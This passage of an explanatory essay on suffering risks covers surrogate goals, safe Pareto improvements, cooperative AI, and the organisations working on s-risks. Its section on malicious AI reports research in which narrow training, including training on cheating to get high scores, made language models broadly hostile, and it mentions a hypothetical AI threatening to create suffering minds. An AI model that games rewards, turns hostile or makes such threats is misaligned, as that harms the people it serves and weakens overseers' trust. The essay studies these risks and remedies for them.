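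Greaves and MacAskill also test how pessimistic one would have to be for bednets to save more lives per dollar. Suppose there will be only 10^14 future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and a billion dollars of careful spending removes 0.001% of that risk. The money then saves 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable, and they also doubt that it belongs in a reasonable range of probabilities, though they are less sure of that.

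DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. This criticism of their test seems right, because they assume even in their pessimistic estimate that the work does some good. If the reasonable range includes cases in which the work does harm, a larger future population makes those cases worse. Their reply also doesn't automatically cover s-risks, because according to DiGiovanni's guide, making AI do what humans intend appears to be neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI.

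For people who use single probabilities, however, even a slight ability to predict an action's effects can be very useful. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of preventing a certain amount of suffering and a 45% chance of causing the same amount. Its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. With chances of 50.5% and 49.5%, it is a hundredth, which can still be enormous when the stakes are astronomical. The sceptic therefore has to show that we can't justify even this slight confidence, or that we should use a range of probabilities that includes 50%.

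Another argument is that refusing to rank actions leads to bad choices. Suppose someone plans to run the improved campaign from the earlier table. They can't rank it against doing nothing, so they agree to swap it for doing nothing. They can't rank doing nothing against the original campaign either, so they swap again. They have exchanged the improved campaign for one that prevents less suffering at every probability. DiGiovanni answers that this argument depends on a doubtful principle, which implies that earlier choices shouldn't affect later ones. Someone who remembers giving up the improved campaign can refuse the second swap.

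In *Announcing* (June 2026), Tremlett and Aldred invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional one. One entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, accepts some of DiGiovanni's answers to the natural response that, if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose any action and may as well assume it is wrong. One of these answers is that we can have reasons to act that don't depend on total consequences, so a person who would otherwise care for a sick relative loses something by acting as if the argument were wrong.

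Another entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, argues that there is no clear line between knowing enough to trust a best guess and knowing too little, and that someone could surely be justified in refusing to press a button guaranteed to cause an overall catastrophe. DiGiovanni draws the line where the ranking depends on arbitrary choices about missing details. That test is workable for a particular action, but it doesn't establish that every real action fails. The treaty, for example, might pass if it protected digital minds without making settlement more likely and had no other side effects large enough to matter.

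Greaves also questions how serious cluelessness is. People choose careers and decide whether to have children when there are good arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Most accept that they have to use their judgement, and we would find it strange if they became unable to act. But they can learn from millions of others who have made similar choices, whereas nobody has been able to check whether an attempt to prevent an s-risk worked.

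## What people who work on s-risks do

Because results are hard to check, people in this field mostly do research. They look for decisions that could lead to an s-risk, ways to influence those decisions, and ways their own work could do harm. Some also draft proposals for AI companies, run courses or write books.

### Choosing what to work on

DiGiovanni's beginner's guide to s-risks sets two criteria for a good intervention. It should affect something contingent, meaning something that could go either way depending on what people do soon, and its effect should persist. Suppose campaigners persuade an AI company to stop its systems from making threats. The campaign achieved little if every company would have done the same a year later, before any AI was powerful enough for its threats to matter, or if the company drops the safeguard from its next model.

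These criteria follow from the longtermist premise, and focusing on the worst outcomes narrows the choice further. Much of the work concerns AI, because AI may let someone hold power for an extremely long time and because companies are already deciding how to build it.

Targeted work tries to block one pathway to an s-risk. It changes only a few things, so its side effects are easier to foresee, but it may be useless if the researchers have misunderstood the pathway. Broad work, such as improving political institutions, could help against dangers nobody has thought of, but it also affects many other things. DiGiovanni leaves open which kind is better given how little we know about the future.

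The guide also warns against plans that other people would work to undo, such as lobbying governments against space exploration.

### Why aligned AI could still cause an s-risk

Making AI do what its designers or users want would remove some dangers. An AI outside human control might start a destructive conflict or run programs that suffer. If people stayed in control, they would also have more time to decide how to settle space.

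AI alignment is not enough to prevent s-risks. People who don't care about digital minds could tell an obedient AI to create vast numbers of them, and a sadistic ruler could use such an AI for torture. Partial progress on alignment could also make a near miss more likely, by producing an AI that has almost learned to care about sentient beings. Alignment is also not necessary to avoid s-risks. An AI that killed everyone and then built paperclips with machines that can't feel would be catastrophic, but it would not cause an s-risk.

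Suppose AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the chance of an s-risk is 1% if it is aligned and 2% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 1.2%. Raising the chance of alignment to 90% lowers this to 1.1%. But if the same work turns some of the remaining failures into near misses, so that unaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing an s-risk, the overall chance rises to 1.4%. Keeping the chance of alignment at 80% and halving the chance that unaligned AI causes an s-risk, from 2% to 1%, would lower the overall chance to 1%.

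DiGiovanni therefore doubts that general alignment work reliably reduces s-risks and favours work on the particular features of AI that could lead to great suffering.

### Preventing destructive conflict between AI systems

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems with different goals can avoid conflict and reach agreements. S-risk researchers work on it mainly to prevent AI systems from carrying out threats or fighting wars in which suffering is a weapon.

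Even very capable systems might fail to agree. One may think an equal split is fair while another thinks each side should get what it contributed, and both may prefer a fight to an unfair deal. Binding commitments can make this worse. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done.

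Commitments can also help. If programs can read each other's code, one can commit to cooperating only with programs that have made the same commitment. Researchers also study when AIs would benefit from revealing private information, and how companies could avoid training systems with incompatible bargaining standards. A more speculative line of work, evidential cooperation in large worlds, concerns agents that can't communicate but make decisions in similar ways. Such an agent might help others achieve their goals because its choice is evidence that they are doing the same.

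### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives an AI something harmless to care about, so that others threaten that instead of what matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes the new goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

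In the earlier example, an AI demanded territory and threatened to create minds in agony if the target refused. The target would lose 10 units if it gave in, and 100 if it refused and the AI carried out the threat. Suppose the AI gains 10 units if the target gives in, and spends 5 units of energy if it carries out the threat.

Now the target's designers make it care as much about the threatener wasting 5 units of energy as about the minds in agony. The threatener can then threaten to waste the energy. The target's losses in the table include only what its designers originally cared about.

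| | Threatener's gain | Target's loss, original threat | Target's loss, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The target refuses and the threat is carried out | −5 | 100 | 0 |

If the target gives in 60% of the time and the threatener always carries out its threat when refused, the threatener expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 from either threat. The target expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 from the original threat, but only 6 from the surrogate one. The target resists threats no better than before, but a failed negotiation now wastes some energy instead of creating minds in agony.

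### When a threatener would accept the substitute

If both threats gain the threatener the same amount, it has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. The target can create a small incentive by responding in the same way to a surrogate threat that takes slightly less energy to carry out, for example 4.9 units instead of 5.

The threatener must also believe the target really cares about the surrogate goal. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the goal is fake and the target would refuse every surrogate threat. It then expects to gain only 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1 from a surrogate threat, so it will make the original one. Now suppose the threatener would lose only 3 units by carrying out a surrogate threat. The target could make up for the threatener's doubt by responding as if it would lose 5. The threatener would then expect to gain about 4.02, slightly more than from the original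 threat.

Another option is to make the target less likely to give in to the original threat. If it gave in only half the time, the threatener's expected gain from that threat would fall to 2.5. But a threatener that didn't know about surrogate goals might make the original threat anyway, and the target's expected loss would then be 55 instead of 46.

A surrogate goal can also invite threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose other civilisations punish anyone who creates minds in agony, which makes carrying out the original threat 20 units worse for the threatener. The threatener then expects to lose 4 by making that threat, so it doesn't. But it still expects to gain 4 from a surrogate threat, because nobody punishes it for wasting energy. The target now loses 6 on average, whereas without the surrogate goal it would have lost nothing.

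The target could avoid this by responding only to surrogate threats that are as burdensome to carry out as the original one. But it may not know how burdensome the original would be, and if it requires too great a burden, the threatener will go back to threatening what matters. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats such private information as a key obstacle. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models it mathematically and notes that it is hard to deflect threats while leaving the threatener neither better nor worse off.

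### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer formalise in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if, for every set of original bargaining strategies under consideration, the change leaves nobody worse off.

The parties therefore don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would have happened without the change. For example, they could agree to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. They would make the same demands as before, but a failure to agree would do less damage.

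*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
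| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to share the wins equally. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better. But 8 is more than the two drivers get in total from any other outcome, so both can gain if they commit to sharing it.

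Before the game, the two players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 units. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

Every payoff in the new game is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The new game keeps some risk of a crash because removing it and changing nothing else would give each driver more reason to dare.

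Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that letting players pay each other makes safe Pareto improvements much more common in randomly generated games. These results assume that players can make binding commitments and will treat games with the same structure in the same way, which real AI systems might not do.

### Why the parties might refuse

An agreement to make conflict less harmful can encourage people to risk it. Someone who would demand 50% of a resource if failed negotiations meant a real war might demand 60% if they meant only a simulated one. The other party would then have a reason to refuse the agreement. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which a party makes the same demands whether or not the other joins the agreement.

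When an AI adopts a surrogate goal may also matter. If it adopts the goal before deciding how to bargain, it will treat threats against that goal as harmful. If its designers fix its demands first, knowing that later threats won't harm them, they may demand too much.

The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would create a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies renegotiation, in which programs replace a wasteful outcome with one that is better for both. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using such a device.

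The 2024 paper identifies conditions under which each party would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. But these results assume that the parties commit at the same time and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni's agenda lists both assumptions as needing further work.

Advanced AI systems might adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, in which case this work would fail the test of contingency. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but worries that people or early AI systems might accidentally rule out these improvements. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The company could avoid this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval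 when no human can be reached.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a place in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours.

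The models should give in to both threats equally often but should not give in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to.

Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training the model further on suitable examples worked much better, as did using three separate prompts, in which the model identified a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat and then responded to the translation. The final prompt did not mention a surrogate goal, so the goal could not influence the model's decision.

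The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the models with further training. But only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method, because GPT-3.5 refused to translate many of the threats.

The experiment used models that are now old, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and they could only give in or refuse. It is good evidence that developers can make a language model respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one. But no threatener chose between the two threats, so the experiment didn't test whether a real one would trust the goal enough to switch to the harmless threat.

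### Avoiding near misses and malicious AI

Something like a surrogate goal might also protect against an AI whose goal gets reversed by mistake. Suppose an AI scores a mind in agony at −100 and a certain harmless pattern of pebbles at −1,000, and both take the same resources to make. If a bug reversed both scores, the AI would fill space with pebbles instead of agony. This wouldn't help if the AI made a subtler mistake, such as confusing smiles with happiness. The AI might also remove the pointless part of its goal when it redesigned itself.

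The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how ordinary training can give language models malicious characters. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff worked on the original paper on emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model hostile more generally. They also found that models can become misaligned after training on examples of cheating to get a high score.

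The group led work on a possible remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model learns to behave that way when told to rather than in general. They remove the instruction before people use the model. According to the review, Anthropic found the technique effective against both cheating and the wider misalignment that can follow from it.

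This is some of the most concrete progress in the field, because other researchers can repeat the experiments and companies can use the method now. It is less clear how much the method reduces s-risks. A technique that stops a chatbot from becoming hostile may not work on a far more capable system, and research on what makes models spiteful could help someone who wanted a spiteful model.

The group has also studied whether AI systems become spiteful when they train on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. By the end of 2025 it had not published the results. If the effect is real, developers could avoid it by training on games that reward cooperation.

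### Keeping malevolent people from uncontrolled power

AI companies may come to own the technology that makes a dictatorship permanent. One way to keep it from malevolent people is to control who can use a company's most capable systems. DiGiovanni's guide recommends better protection against hackers and stronger checks on company leaders. For example, a company could require people from several departments to approve any change to a powerful model's instructions.

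Such measures also protect against people who are ambitious but not cruel, so they have wider support than s-risk work. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) includes plans to work with AI companies on safeguards against attempts to seize power.

Althaus and Baumann also suggest developing hard-to-fake tests for malevolent traits. Even a good test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for powerful positions are malevolent, and a test flags 90% of them but also 5% of the others. It would flag nine malevolent candidates and about 50 who are not. Governments could also misuse such a test to exclude their opponents.

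Checks within companies seem safer, because they limit what anyone can do and don't require judging anyone's character. They could still do harm if they mainly protected the people already in charge. For example, strong security keeps out thieves, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to remove a leader who abuses the technology.

### Early rules for digital minds

Rules against creating or mistreating digital minds that can suffer would block the pathway in which a civilisation uses them as cheap labour. There is a case for making such rules early, because a ban would face less opposition now, while no industry depends on digital minds that we know can suffer. Factory farming is hard to abolish partly because companies have already built the farms and shoppers expect cheap meat.

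Little of this work has produced results so far. Alistair Stewart, who works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, organised a conference on AI, animals and digital minds in London in 2025, according to the Center's *Team* page. Conferences can bring together people who might later write laws, but they don't protect anyone directly.

Early rules could also be wrong in ways that last. If a law protected only digital minds with humanlike emotions, companies might build minds that suffer in less familiar ways, and defend the law because their business depends on it. Requiring governments to review the rules regularly would reduce this danger, but would also give opponents repeated chances to weaken the rules.

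### Encouraging concern about suffering

An s-risk can happen only if the people or AI systems with the most power fail to prevent it. If more of them cared about suffering, every kind of s-risk would become less likely. The Center for Reducing Suffering therefore develops and publishes arguments for suffering-focused ethics. DiGiovanni's guide also suggests arguing against pure retribution, the belief that it is good in itself to make wrongdoers suffer.

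These arguments might provoke opponents to promote the opposite view, or persuade someone to try to reduce suffering by any means, without considering how badly a drastic plan could go wrong. DiGiovanni recommends making arguments that would interest thoughtful people who disagree, and acting on them cautiously.

Some people who work on s-risks try to expand the moral circle, the range of beings whose interests people take into account. Campaigners might start with farmed animals and then turn to wild animals and digital minds. This could prevent s-risks that result from indifference, but people who value digital lives might also want to create more of them.

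Suppose an indifferent civilisation would create a trillion digital minds, 10% of them miserable, while a more caring one would create ten trillion, 2% of them miserable. The more caring civilisation would have a smaller share of miserable minds but twice as many of them, 200 billion rather than 100 billion. Campaigners could reduce the risk of this outcome by arguing that we should avoid causing suffering, without also arguing that we should fill space with happy minds.

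Moral circle expansion could also make a near miss worse. An AI trained to care about all sentient beings but mistaken about what is good for them could harm far more of them than an AI that ignored them.

### Better politics and preparation for later

Better political institutions could reduce s-risks even if people's values don't change. Suppose 10% of voters care strongly about digital minds and the rest hardly think about them. If the largest party can ignore everyone else, that 10% may achieve nothing. If parties have to compromise, the minority can offer its support on other issues in return for a ban on creating digital minds that suffer. The majority may give up very little by agreeing if other designs work almost as well.

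The Center for Reducing Suffering has studied reforms that might encourage compromise and reduce polarisation. International cooperation could slow races to build AI, and stable democracies would make it harder for malevolent people to gain power. However, many people already work on these problems for other reasons, so one more person may make little difference. Compromise could also slow action against an s-risk if powerful groups could block any law they disliked.

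Some researchers prepare for later efforts to reduce s-risks by writing about the conditions that make s-risks more likely and by studying subjects such as history, economics and machine learning. This work would come too late if AI leads to a lock-in first, as would money saved for future altruists.

### The two main organisations

The Center on Long-Term Risk began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses. According to its *Transparency* page, it spent $28,422 in 2014. It is now an independent London charity funded by individuals and by institutions such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

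Jesse Clifton stepped down as the group's executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook took over. Taylor left in August, while Cook stayed on as managing director, with Niels Warncke leading the experimental research. The group ran its fifth summer fellowship with four fellows, but cut back on other community-building because of the departures.

For 2026, it planned to hire one to three experimental researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. It asked donors for $400,000 to pay for this growth and keep a year's reserves. It also planned to turn its work on safe Pareto improvements into specific requests to AI companies. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda also includes testing whether current models would make commitments that rule out such agreements, and preparing to use AI for more of the research.

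The Center for Reducing Suffering is newer and smaller. Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020, according to the EA Forum (2020), the effective altruism movement's online forum. The center reports in *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024) that in 2024 it ran its first introductory fellowship on s-risks and gave away thousands of books.

The Center for Reducing Suffering grew from three people to seven in 2025, the equivalent of about five full-time staff. It put its usual budget at around $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026, or about $40,000 for each full-time position (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). A co-founder explained that many of the staff work part-time, pay is moderate and the co-founder doesn't need a regular salary.

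The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set out plans for a second fellowship, more research and regular meetings. The group also planned to publish Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*, which came out in 2026. Individual donors provide all of the group's funding.

### Whether s-risks are still neglected

In 2016, the argument that s-risks were neglected was that only one organisation was dedicated to them. There are now at least two, but both are small. Together they asked donors for $600,000 for 2026, and a few departures were enough to disrupt the larger one. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) reported that some of its summer fellows had moved on to organisations that focus more broadly on the long-term future.

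However, counting only dedicated organisations leaves out a lot of relevant work. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on the research on emergent misalignment. Forethought studies space governance and attempts to seize power. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) lists a March 2026 seminar on safe Pareto improvements, which university researchers also study. Work on political polarisation is relevant too, though most people who do it have probably never heard of s-risks.

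Some kinds of s-risk work are more neglected than others. Research on surrogate goals still depends on a few authors, several of whom have worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so one more capable researcher could make a noticeable difference. The same person would probably add much less to work on political polarisation or general AI safety.

Like Althaus and Gloor, Baumann expects some of the easiest opportunities to still be open. This is plausible for problems like the side effects of surrogate goals, where researchers can learn something from an experiment within months. It is less plausible for problems like predicting the values of distant civilisations, which may have attracted few people because nobody knows how to make progress on them.
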